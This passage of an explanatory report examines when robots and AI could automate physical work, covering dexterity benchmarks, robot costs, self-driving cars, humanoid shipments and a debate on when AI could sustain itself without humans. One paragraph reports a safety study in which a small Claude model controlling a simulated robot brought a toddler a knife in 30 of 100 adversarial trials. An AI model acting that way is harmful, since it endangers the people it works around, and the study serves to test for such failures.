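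He doubts that the usual substitutes can close this "100,000-year data gap". Videos of people working don't record the exact motions of their hands, and it is hard to recover three-dimensional movement from a flat picture. Simulation works for backflips but has not worked for useful handwork. Steering robots by hand is tedious and produces only one hour of data per hour of work.

If Goldberg's figure means reading around the clock, it comes to about 880 million hours. About 440,000 operators working full time could record that much in a year. At $20 an hour, their wages would be about $18 billion, which the largest AI companies could afford, although they would also need the robots. Getting enough variety would be harder. A million hours of folding towels would add little after the first few thousand, so operators would need to work with a vast range of objects in many different places.

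The size of the gap also depends on whether data is measured in bytes or hours. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* reports a 2024 calculation by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had trained on. A robot's sensors can record up to a terabyte a day, so physical experience is plentiful in bytes. But the child has been awake for only about 16,000 hours, and learns to use a spoon in a tiny fraction of the time Goldberg thinks robots need. Goldberg's figure therefore describes what today's methods might require, and a better method could make it irrelevant.

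Robots at work could supply some of the data. Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering to make a robot good enough to sell, then letting it learn on the job, as Waymo's taxis and Ambi Robotics' package-sorting machines do. But experience doesn't pass easily between different robots. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (July 2026), Parada called moving skills from one robot body to another "incredibly difficult". Even so, Google DeepMind's new model could adapt to a new machine in a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

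### Whether robots need touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks that video is the wrong data, no matter how much of it there is. Deep learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already had good ways to capture them. They have no comparable way to record the sense of touch, which Brooks argues human dexterity depends on. In September 2025, he predicted that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

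People can find one shirt in a full gym bag without looking, by its texture and how it resists when pulled. Holson says robots are much worse at this. Touch sensors are expensive, delicate and far less advanced than cameras.

But cameras can replace touch better than Holson expected. He had included a key and a peanut butter sandwich in his list of challenges because he thought they would require a robot to sense force. When he visited Physical Intelligence, he learned that its robots did both tasks using only cameras. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he explains that a camera on the wrist shows the rubber fingers bending and the knife pressing into the bread, and the model infers the force from that. This weakens Brooks's argument when the contact is visible, but much less when it is hidden, as with the gym bag or a plumber feeling for a nut behind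 a boiler.

Human video may also be more useful than Goldberg thinks. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that as its models grew, they became able to transfer information from human video to robot tasks. A robot that can already grasp doesn't have to recover every finger movement from a video if it only needs the video to determine what to do next.

This may be how robots can now learn from a single demonstration. On August 20, 2026, the startup Generalist announced that its latest model could do a new task after one human demonstration. About a week later, another startup, Skild AI, said its S1 model could learn tasks up to ten minutes long from one video. If these abilities hold up outside the companies' own tests, they remove much of the work of teaching each new task. Both models had already trained on a great deal of data before they saw the demonstration, so the results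 don't show that robots can do without it.

A robot that learns a skill from one example may not be able to apply it to a different object. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, considers handling new rooms and backgrounds basically solved, at least for his company. He is less sure whether a robot that learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zipper could do the same with a backpack that has buckles.

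### Holson's household tasks

Holson's challenges are a useful check on such claims because the companies didn't choose the tasks. He was disappointed that robots could kickbox but not do chores, so in September 2025 he published a list of 15 jobs, including opening doors, folding an inside-out T-shirt and washing a greasy pan. A robot had to work without human control and could take up to ten times as long as Holson did. He expected it to be a year or more before robots could do the hardest tasks.

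Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence had done ten of them. (Scientific American counts 11, but the company excludes the orange-peeling task because its robot used a metal tool, which the rules forbid.) The average success rate was 52%, and the robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. For most tasks, operators spent less than nine hours collecting demonstrations. The sock task took 176 successful examples.

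The rules may partly explain the slowness, since the first robot to finish a task within the time limit won the medal, and only later challengers had to beat its time. The company also says it didn't do everything it could to raise success rates. The Chinese firm Xingdong Era soon improved on some of the results. In April 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026), it peeled an orange without tools and turned the sock inside out 30% faster than Physical Intelligence, using fewer examples.

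Robots struggle more with new settings. Holson said that the same robot might fail if the table, lighting or sock were different, and that each step toward generality seems to need about ten times as much data. A robot that succeeds with one sock after eight hours of demonstrations might need 80 hours to handle most socks, and 800 to handle them in most homes. Learning from a single demonstration, a later development, could greatly reduce the data needed for each step.

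Holson published a second list of tasks in January 2026, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*. A robot has to hammer a nail until the head is flush with the wood, catch an egg thrown from at least three feet away, open a granola bar, and put a duvet cover on. He summed up the state of robotics as "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". The egg arrives in under a second, so patience doesn't help a robot catch it.

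More than seven months later, just after the August games, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the 15 new tasks, and none seems to have appeared since. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the tasks are harder and some, such as throwing a yo-yo, have little commercial value. But customers would pay for a robot that can make a bed, and no company has claimed to have solved that task either.

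Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away. After robots completed the first list, he said at least six. He didn't shorten the forecast further because turning a laboratory demonstration into a product can take many years. Waymo, for example, was driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

### Car parts on a working line

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind released a robot model that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable so far. The company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, such as serving food with tongs and tying a bow on a gift box. Compared with earlier models, success rates rose by up to 100% on some tasks and speed by up to 30%. A doubled success rate could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%, so a customer can't judge how good the robot is from the gain alone.

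Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It took metal brackets from a bin in the order the line needed them and put them into the right containers. One model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time. Song (宋) (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or the pace of the line, so the result doesn't show how fast the robot works.

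If the 96% refers to single brackets, a robot that packed one a minute would get about 19 wrong in an eight-hour shift. Some factories could tolerate that if a person were nearby to fix mistakes. Metal brackets are also easier to handle than socks because they keep their shape. The trial is more encouraging about new settings. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said a few weeks of additional training had improved the model a lot and that it lost little performance when it moved to the real production line.

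The trial doesn't show how much setup the next job would need. Understanding AI describes a robot from the Chinese company Galbot that took about 40 seconds to move each box from a pharmacy warehouse shelf to a chute, though Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. The robot had to be trained on every new product, which took only five minutes. A warehouse with a stable catalog would rarely need this training, but it would be impractical for plumbing work, where every house has unfamiliar parts.

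### Language models at the controls

General language models with little or no practice controlling robots now compete with models built to do so. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had them control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practiced a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted ten new versions of the task, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

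OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra never failed at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

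Moravec could have predicted much of that list. The conveyor task is an exception because fitting a part takes precision. It suggests that robots are becoming able to handle hard, regular objects before cloth. The simulated test is better evidence than the factory trial of how robots handle new settings, because it changed the scene every time. It is weaker evidence of how they handle contact, because a simulated dish only approximates the weight and friction of a real one.

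Astra's results also challenge the data-gap explanation. Astra had five practice attempts at each task and no operator to imitate, and it partly made up for this by writing and testing programs. This worked when a program could describe the movement, as with the abacus, but failed completely with laundry.

How well a language model controls a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move. A simulated competition called RoboColiseum found a similar division in October. General models did better than specialized ones at following instructions and judging space, but worse at opening doors and pouring, according to Xinzhiyuan (新智元) in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！*. In one test, a model recognized a pot but gripped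 it awkwardly. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. It had the dexterity but lacked the common sense to use the handles, so progress in common sense, another skill AI may automate late, may help with physical manipulation.

Robot control has improved faster with the newest models. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, on five robot benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the three months to November 2026. It had risen only from 17% to 25% in the previous year. The paper also reports that Astra and Fable 5.2 now rank first and second in Playground's index of robot control, ahead of every specialized model. On precision tasks, systems had made no measurable progress in the year to August.

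Playground, which evaluates robot models for companies, calculates that if this pace continues, the top model will be able to do about 90% of the hardest tasks in one major test of physical robots by late 2027. That projection is based on only three months of progress, and Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved. Dexterity has so far arrived late, as claimed, but there is now some doubt that it will then improve slowly, and forecasts of slow progress based on the robots of 2025 need revising.

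### Tasks that take hours

None of these tests lasts nearly as long as a working day. Holson calls two tasks in his second list long-horizon, frying an egg and taking out the trash, but they take a person less than five minutes. Rebuilding an engine or assembling kitchen cabinets takes hours, and the robot has to keep track of which screws it has already tightened.

Robots have little memory of what they have seen and done. A language model can keep its whole conversation in memory, but camera images take up far too much space for a robot to do the same. Physical Intelligence's latest model, as of early September, compressed what it had seen into text and could remember up to 15 minutes. In RoboColiseum, the full system put blocks into a box in all four layouts tested. Without a record of its earlier actions, it succeeded in two layouts, and in the others it picked up the block and then kept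 repeating the same failed move.

Errors also accumulate over a long job. If a job has 60 steps and a robot gets each one right 96% of the time, it will finish without a mistake in about 9% of attempts. At Physical Intelligence's 52% success rate, a robot would complete four tasks in a row only 7% of the time. Repairing mistakes along the way would raise these figures, as it does for software agents, but physical mistakes are often harder to undo. A robot that cuts a board too short needs a new one, whereas a coding agent can restore an earlier version of a file.

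Theophile Gervet, president of the startup Genesis AI, isn't worried about long tasks. He thinks robotics companies should provide skills that last five to ten minutes and leave the planning to general AI models, which are improving rapidly. This would work well for a series of separate chores, but *Understanding AI* objects that people often change their plans because of what they learn while working. A carpenter who feels that a wall is soft stops hanging the cabinet and looks for a leak. A robot will keep hanging the cabinet if the model that moves its hands doesn't pass that information to the planning model.

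### Heat and falls

Overheating motors limit how long humanoid robots can work, and better AI alone would not fix this. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University found that their humanoid's motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes of continuous use, especially when it crouched. The Unitree G1, one of the most common humanoids, had the same problem. A year or two before July 2026, it could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for at most five minutes and then had to rest for 30 minutes or more. By July 2026, it could work for five to 15 minutes and then needed ten minutes of rest, so it could work between a third and three-fifths of the time.

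Engineers can reduce this overheating. In April 2026, a humanoid built by the Chinese company Honor won a half marathon in Beijing in less than the human record time of about 57 minutes. PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that the robot had a liquid-cooling system, which an Honor engineer expects could be useful in industry. Running loads the legs differently from crouching with a heavy box, but the race shows that a humanoid's legs don't have to overheat after ten minutes.

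Falling is harder to prevent. A humanoid on two legs has to keep balancing, so it collapses if it loses power. A few of Agility Robotics' robots fell when they crouched but worked normally once they stood up again. A circuit board had flexed slightly with every step until, after thousands of steps, crouching disconnected a cable. A short demonstration would not have revealed this fault. A robot can also hurt someone while trying to stay upright, because it has to throw a leg forward very fast. Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters away from a full-size walking robot.

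Agility has kept its robots in enclosures away from workers, and plans to let them out once they can slow down or stop when a person comes near. The company 1X makes its home robot light and soft, but excludes families with young children from its first tests. Holson prefers a robot with arms on a wheeled base, which stays upright without power. Wheels would be enough for packing car parts on a factory floor, but a plumber's robot has to get down the cellar stairs.

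## What robots cost and how fast they spread

A robot that could climb down cellar stairs and mend a pipe would not replace a plumber if it cost more than the plumber. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots are cheaper than people for only about 1% of the US work they can do today.

### Anthropic's robot exposure index

Anthropic counts any autonomous machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them as a robot. That includes an automated car wash but not a surgical system that a doctor steers, according to InternetUA's *Роботи вже здатні виконувати три чверті фізичної роботи у США* (2026). Claude rated about 19,000 tasks from some 900 occupations by the kind of setting in which existing robots could do them:

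- a place designed for robots, such as an assembly line
- a fairly orderly workplace, such as a warehouse where people also work
- an unpredictable place, such as a city street

The researchers then weighted the tasks by how long they take and how many people do them. Choi (최) (2026) reports in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* that physical tasks take up 46% of US working hours. Robots can do 74% of this work, or 34% of all working hours, but most of it only in limited settings. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed to automation, while nursing and general repair are not, because robots can do little of that work even in highly controlled surroundings.

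The study estimated the annual cost of a robot that does as much work as a person, including purchase, installation, maintenance, power and supervision. Robots were cheaper than people for tasks that make up 0.3% of working time. Packing is one of the few jobs where robots can compete, and they can do 97% of the work. Welding shows why they can't compete in most jobs. A robot with cameras can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the result. Choi reports that automating all of this would cost about five times as much as employing the welder.

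### What Claude's ratings can establish

The figures for the 19,000 tasks are estimates, since nobody timed robots doing them. Nakamura (中村) (2026), in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, explains that Claude helped estimate the working time, the robots' abilities and the costs, and that it sometimes judged an ability from examples of similar work. A language model can apply the same criteria to every task, so the ranking of jobs is probably more reliable than the totals. But the model can't correct for missing evidence. Robot companies publish their successes, and Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, found that most demonstrations show robots tuned to one task in one place. If Claude gave such demonstrations too much weight, the 74% figure is too high.

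The 0.3% share is very sensitive to the cost estimates. If robots were 20% cheaper, it would rise to 0.8%. That is still below 1%, so robots would be too expensive for almost all work even if the estimates were that much too high.

Anthropic also compared its ratings with job outcomes over the past 50 years, a test that Schaal's index did not have. Wages and employment fell further in jobs rated as more exposed to robots. But competition from China hit many of the same factory jobs, and Claude may have known which occupations had declined when it rated them. In a separate study of AI and jobs, Anthropic notes that research on how industrial robots affect employment has reached opposite conclusions. It also cites a prominent estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring. Ten years later, employment in most of those jobs had kept growing.

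### Why the forecast says forty years

If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, Anthropic calculates, it will take 40 years until robots are cheaper for 10% of tasks. The past trend is about 3% a year. After 40 years at that rate, a robot costs 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%, of what it costs now. The forecast therefore amounts to saying that prices have to fall by 70%, and the date depends on how fast they do so:

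| Yearly fall in price | Years until prices are 70% lower |
|---|---|
| 3% | 40 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 20% | 5 to 6 |
| 40% | 2 to 3 |

Humanoids have recently become cheaper much faster than 3% a year. Goldman Sachs estimated in early 2024 that the cost of making one had dropped by about 40% in a year. Unitree launched its G1 at $16,000 in 2024 and its R1 at $5,900 in 2025. The R1 is smaller and simpler, so comparing their prices overstates the fall in cost.

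But according to Understanding AI, a robot's sticker price has historically been well under half the total cost of deploying it. If the other costs stayed the same, even free robots would reduce the total by less than half, well short of 70%.

Anthropic's figures for ability are more direct evidence on the premise that the late skills arrive slowly. In a typical year, engineers have brought about 2% of the remaining physical work within reach of robots. At that pace, it would take about 34 years to halve the 26% of physical work that robots still can't do. Robot control improved sharply in late 2026, so the pace may already have increased, but it is too early to tell.

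### A robot compared with a worker

Suppose a warehouse worker costs an employer $25 an hour, or $50,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. A robot for the same job costs $100,000 plus $120,000 for setup, or $44,000 a year over five years. Maintenance adds $10,000, electricity $1,000, and a tenth of a supervisor's time $15,000, for a total of $70,000 a year.

Rivière and Denain report that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people but can work 20 hours a day. At a third of human speed, a robot that runs 20 hours a day for 300 days does as much work as a person does in 2,000 hours. The robot's work costs $35 per human-equivalent hour, compared with $25 for a human worker.

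The prices and overheads in this example are assumptions, but changing them one at a time shows which matter most:

| Change to the example | Yearly cost | Human hours replaced | Cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70,000 | 2,000 | $35 |
| One eight-hour shift, 250 days a year | $59,000 | 667 | $89 |
| The robot is free | $50,000 | 2,000 | $25 |
| The robot works twice as fast | $70,000 | 4,000 | $17.50 |
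| Robot and setup cost $20,000 each | $34,000 | 2,000 | $17 |

A free robot would only match the worker's cost, while one that worked twice as fast would clearly cost less. Running the robot for long hours also helps, which favors big warehouses over small workshops. These costs also depend on the robot working without frequent stops. If it had to stop as often as the Unitree G1 does, the cost would rise to between $58 and $105 an hour.

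This helps explain why some very expensive robots sell. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes from containers, costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000 but appears to work faster than a person. If it cost $400,000 and worked only at human speed, its purchase price would come to about $13 per hour of human work over the same five years, compared with $10 for the slow $100,000 robot.

### What happened with self-driving cars

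Driving is among the jobs most exposed to robots in Anthropic's index, and it has the longest record of forecasts to check. In 1995, a Carnegie Mellon minivan steered itself for 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego while a person worked the pedals. In 2009, Google began testing self-driving cars on public roads in a project that later became Waymo.

In 2015, Chris Urmson, the head of Google's self-driving car project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driver's license. A year later, Ford announced that it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president predicted that driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. None of this happened. Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, 11 years after its first road tests.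 Waymo now operates in 11 cities, but nobody can buy a fully self-driving car.

By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a person at the wheel, and Waymo calculated that they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. *Understanding AI* attributes their slow spread to legal opposition, the work of buying and maintaining a fleet, and above all the huge number of rare situations on the road.

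Once Waymo's service worked, though, it grew quickly. Waymo provided about 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, and reported over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026.

The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins think robots learning to handle objects are now about where self-driving cars were in 2015. If so, dependable general robots would arrive in the early 2030s and still be uncommon several years later. Most robot mistakes are less dangerous than a car's, which is an advantage. But a general robot has to master many kinds of work, whereas Waymo had to master only driving.

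### Where humanoid robots work now

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots companies are shipping. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports three counts for the first half of 2026. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide and Counterpoint more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. IDC counted nearly 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) puts China's share at about 78%.

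Humanoid robot shipments have continued to grow since. Counterpoint put worldwide shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at more than 16,000, mainly because of demand from shops, theme parks and public venues (DIGITIMES, *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊*, 2026). Morgan Stanley nearly doubled its forecast for shipments in China in 2026, from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, 2026).

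Most of these robots don't replace workers. Entertainment, research, education and data collection accounted for over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint data described in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (Yang (杨), 2026). Guiding visitors and helping in shops accounted for about 19%. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and logistics for 5%, so only about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in those six months.

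The humanoid robots already in use mostly have narrow jobs. AgiBot's robots work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. The battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. This is impressive because the connectors hang on flexible cables. *Understanding AI* notes that a large share of humanoid deployments consist of moving rigid objects, turning packages, packing boxes or folding clothes. Companies look for work that varies too much for conventional machines but not too much for a learning robot.

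*Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the United States, Agility Robotics has more than $300 million in committed orders from customers including Amazon and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm. That would pay about 6,000 workers $50,000 each for one year, though the orders run over several years. Tesla says it has begun producing its Optimus humanoid.

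Robots without legs do far more work than robots with them. The first industrial robot, a single arm called Unimate, started at a General Motors plant in 1961. Amazon has deployed over a million robots, though most have limited autonomy. Vulcan, one of its more capable machines, picks and stows items as different as books and bags of candy at close to human speed, and calls a person when it gets stuck. But Vulcan is a fixed arm in an area that people stay out of, so its success is evidence that robots can work in Anthropic's first kind of setting, not in streets or homes.

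### Whether a cheap general robot would break the trend

Most industrial robots still follow scripted routines, so engineers must set them up again for each new job. A general robot that could start work after an instruction or a single demonstration would avoid much of this setup cost. Past prices are therefore of little use for estimating what such a robot would cost to use. Anthropic's study also includes a scenario in which progress accelerates.

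Mass production would also make the hardware cheaper. If its price fell by 20% each time total output doubled, roughly as the price of solar panels has, a 70% reduction would take five or six doublings. If humanoid shipments keep growing at their current rate, that could happen within a few years.

RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, argues that humanoids are already approaching cost parity with human labor across much of the world economy, and will replace workers as quickly as cars replaced horses, which took about fifteen years. Hardware costs alone can make this look plausible, since a $20,000 robot that runs for 30,000 hours costs 67 cents an hour. But a robot that works at a third of human speed needs three hours, plus setup and supervision, to do one hour of a person's work. The comparison with cars also overlooks that cars were faster than the horses they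 replaced, while this robot is slower than a person.

Supervision may be the hardest cost to reduce. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested Claude models controlling a simulated robot in everyday situations. One of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, although the models nearly always behaved safely when given the same situations as text. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower, but an employer couldn't leave such a robot alone with the public. If one person can watch only two robots instead of ten, the cost of the cheap robot in the last row of the cost table rises from $17 to $47 an hour, nearly twice the worker's cost.

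Forecasters have been too optimistic about general robots for decades. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. Robots at the time could not learn a task from one demonstration, so these mistakes are only weak evidence about the next ten years. InternetUA reports that business surveys suggest US robot use could nearly double within three years, but much of that growth could come from additional warehouse arms and carts rather than general robots.

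Forty years is therefore a reasonable forecast only if robots keep needing as much setup and supervision as they do now. General models could shorten that time a great deal. Falling setup costs would be an earlier sign of this than rising shipments, because shipments can also rise when buyers such as theme parks order many humanoids that only ever do one job.

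## Whether agency or dexterity holds back full automation

Renovating a kitchen takes both skilled hands and the ability to remember a plan. Even a cheap robot with skilled hands could not do the job if the AI controlling it forgot the plan within hours. The second premise is that most remote and physical jobs need the late skills. Testing it requires estimating how much work each skill, on its own, keeps from being automated.

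### How much work needs each skill

*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimates that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. The two economists wanted to know who could keep working during the COVID-19 pandemic. Using surveys of workers in nearly 1,000 occupations, they ruled out any occupation that met at least one of 15 conditions, such as working outdoors every day, walking for most of the day, or using email less than once a month. The remaining occupations made up 37% of jobs, and their share of wages was higher because they pay more on average.

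None of the conditions measures how much planning or judgment a job takes. The jobs that remained include 87% of those in management and 97% of those in law, where people spend months on one case or negotiate with someone whose aims they have to guess. AI could therefore do a job that "can be done from home" without a body, but the AI would still need agency and common sense.

Some of the classifications are odd. Childcare workers passed all 15 tests, although Dingel and Neiman gave them zero when rating occupations by hand. Nearly all teachers also passed, which made sense while schools were teaching online. Counting teachers as failing would lower the share of jobs that pass from 37% to about 31%.

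Jobs that failed the tests don't necessarily need skilled hands either. Most jobs that failed on a single condition did so because they involve working directly with the public. That condition alone excluded 8.6% of all US jobs. Erdil points out that pharmacists and teachers work in person without needing much dexterity. A pharmacist's manual work is mostly counting pills and labeling bottles, and a teacher is in the room mainly to keep order and notice which students are confused.

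The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that in 2023 more than 99.5% of workers had to grasp or hold things by hand, but this figure includes tasks as minor as a teacher wiping the board. The time spent on such tasks varies by job. They take up between one third and two thirds of the day for 86% of barbers, and 2% or less for 42% of computer programmers.

Working hours give a better estimate than whole jobs. According to McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us* (November 2025), physical work takes up about 35% of US working hours. Jobs that people can't do from home make up 63% of employment. Assuming all jobs have similar hours, people in those jobs would spend more than 40% of their time on nonphysical work even if they did all the physical work.

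McKinsey also estimates that existing technology, including laboratory demonstrations, could not do the work that takes up 43% of working hours. Nonphysical work accounts for 21 percentage points of this and physical work for 22. The nonphysical figure is probably too low, because McKinsey assesses activities separately and agency is largely the ability to join them together. The physical figure may be too high, because it implies that robots can do 37% of physical work, half the share that Anthropic's robot index found, though Anthropic included work that robots can do only in specially designed settings. On balance, agency and common sense probably hold back the automation of more working hours than dexterity does.

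### Two imagined worlds

Most jobs need several skills at once, so it helps to imagine two worlds in which AI has gained either agency or dexterity, but not both. In the first, AI has perfect judgment and can pursue a plan for years, but there are no useful robots, so people wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. In the second, robots have hands as good as a person's, but AI loses track of what it is doing after an hour.

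| Job | Perfect judgment, no robots | Perfect hands, one-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant | Disappears | Stays, though AI does the short tasks |
| Shelf stacker | Stays | Disappears |
| Pharmacist | An assistant with an earpiece takes over | Most work at the counter disappears |
| Teacher | An adult keeps order while AI plans and explains | Stays, because AI can't follow a pupil's progress through the year |
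| Plumber | A novice with an earpiece does the simpler repairs | Robots replace taps, but people still manage bathroom renovations |
| Surgeon | Stays, because instructions can't replace practiced hands | Robots do short operations, but people still manage the patient's care |

In the first world, AI could take over most of the nonphysical 65% of working hours. People would keep some of those hours because customers, patients or pupils want a person there. Many people still working with their hands would lose the advantage of knowing more than a beginner. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 81% of US workers needed on-the-job training in 2024. AI instructions through an earpiece could replace the part of that training that teaches workers what to do next, but a waiter would still have to practice carrying four plates.

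In the second world, people would become supervisors. Robots could pack boxes, clean hotel rooms and cut hair, because each takes less than an hour. On longer jobs, someone would have to tell the robot every hour what it had finished and what to do next. If one person could do this for ten robots, physical work would need a tenth of today's labor, which would free about 31% of all working hours. AI would also take over remote work made up of short tasks, such as answering simple customer calls. Even so, perfect judgment would probably free considerably more hours than perfect dexterity.

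Leaving itself notes would help the forgetful AI only if it acted on them. In their podcast, Erdil and Barnett discuss Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a web browser. Barnett had watched it read the same content over and over because it couldn't find the button for the next page. Like Claude in Mount Moon, it probably had the knowledge it needed but didn't use it.

### Robots in Tokyo, operators in Manila

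A robot can fail at a task because of its body or the AI controlling it. One way to find out which is to have a person control the same robot. If the person succeeds, the body was good enough for the task.

In Tokyo, the startup Telexistence has put robots that restock shelves in more than 300 convenience stores since 2022, and people in Manila watch them around the clock. Human Progress reports that when a robot drops a can, an operator may use a virtual-reality headset and joysticks to help recover it. According to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, about 60 operators step in roughly 4% of the time and earn $250 to $315 a month.

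For the cans that operators recover, the AI was the obstacle. But Telexistence chose a job that suited its robots, so the operators' success doesn't show that a robot's body is good enough for plumbing. A failure under human control would also be hard to interpret, because operators usually can't feel what the robot is touching and might fail at a task that its hands could do.

The stores also show that automating the last few percent can matter little to a business. With one robot per store, the operators' pay comes to about $50 to $63 per robot per month. At that price, Telexistence could make money even if the AI never improved, although the operators' work also helps train the AI to work without them. Stocking shelves in Tokyo has become partly remote work, so jobs can move between Dingel and Neiman's two categories.

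### When AI could do without people

A robot that needs help 4% of the time is nearly autonomous for a shop's purposes, but it would be useless if nobody could help it. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a milestone that allows no help. **Self-sufficient AI** is a population of AI systems, together with the robots, factories, mines and power plants they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from them and build data centers.

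In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when this might happen. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee, the journalist who compared teaching robots to walk with teaching them to hammer, thinks the chance of it happening within 20 years is below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

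Much of the gap between Cotra and Lee comes from whether they think robots are limited mainly by their AI or also by their bodies. Cotra points out that companies already make humanoid robots by the thousands, and thinks these are of little use mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands, which have nothing like a person's sense of touch.

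We can extrapolate from current production only if today's robot bodies are good enough. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. If manufacturers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their output every year, they will have made 100 million by the end of 2036 and a billion by the end of 2040. Cotra's date is therefore feasible as far as production is concerned, provided that today's bodies are good enough. Otherwise, Lee's 10 to 20 years will only start once someone builds a prototype with the necessary abilities.

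Lee also objects that robot bodies wear out. A human body can work for decades and heal itself, whereas a robot may have to go back to the factory because a motor in its elbow has worn down. Such wear would greatly reduce the number of robots at work. In the example above, manufacturers would make about 51 million robots in 2036. If each worked for only a week and nobody repaired it, about a million would be working at any time. Cotra's forecast therefore requires robots that last or can repair each other cheaply.

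They also disagree about the last 1% of tasks. Lee expects companies to keep buying specialized machines that do 95 to 99% of a job and hiring people for the rest, because this is cheaper than using humanoids. The remaining tasks are scattered, so one person has to be at a mine in Chile while another crawls under a house to connect a cable. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of these tasks together, much as language models learned to write essays, answer history questions and program at around the same time.

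The knowledge needed to make chips is harder still to assess. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that chipmakers will have good reason to train AI on this knowledge before any such disappearance, because they can't meet the demand for chips. An AI without the knowledge could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

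It is unclear how quickly trial and error would work. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan) discusses the same problem in ordinary companies. Narayanan thinks AI will often have to learn to handle rare cases by doing real tasks inside organizations, which would limit how fast it could learn. In a chip factory, each failed experiment could also use up time and materials.

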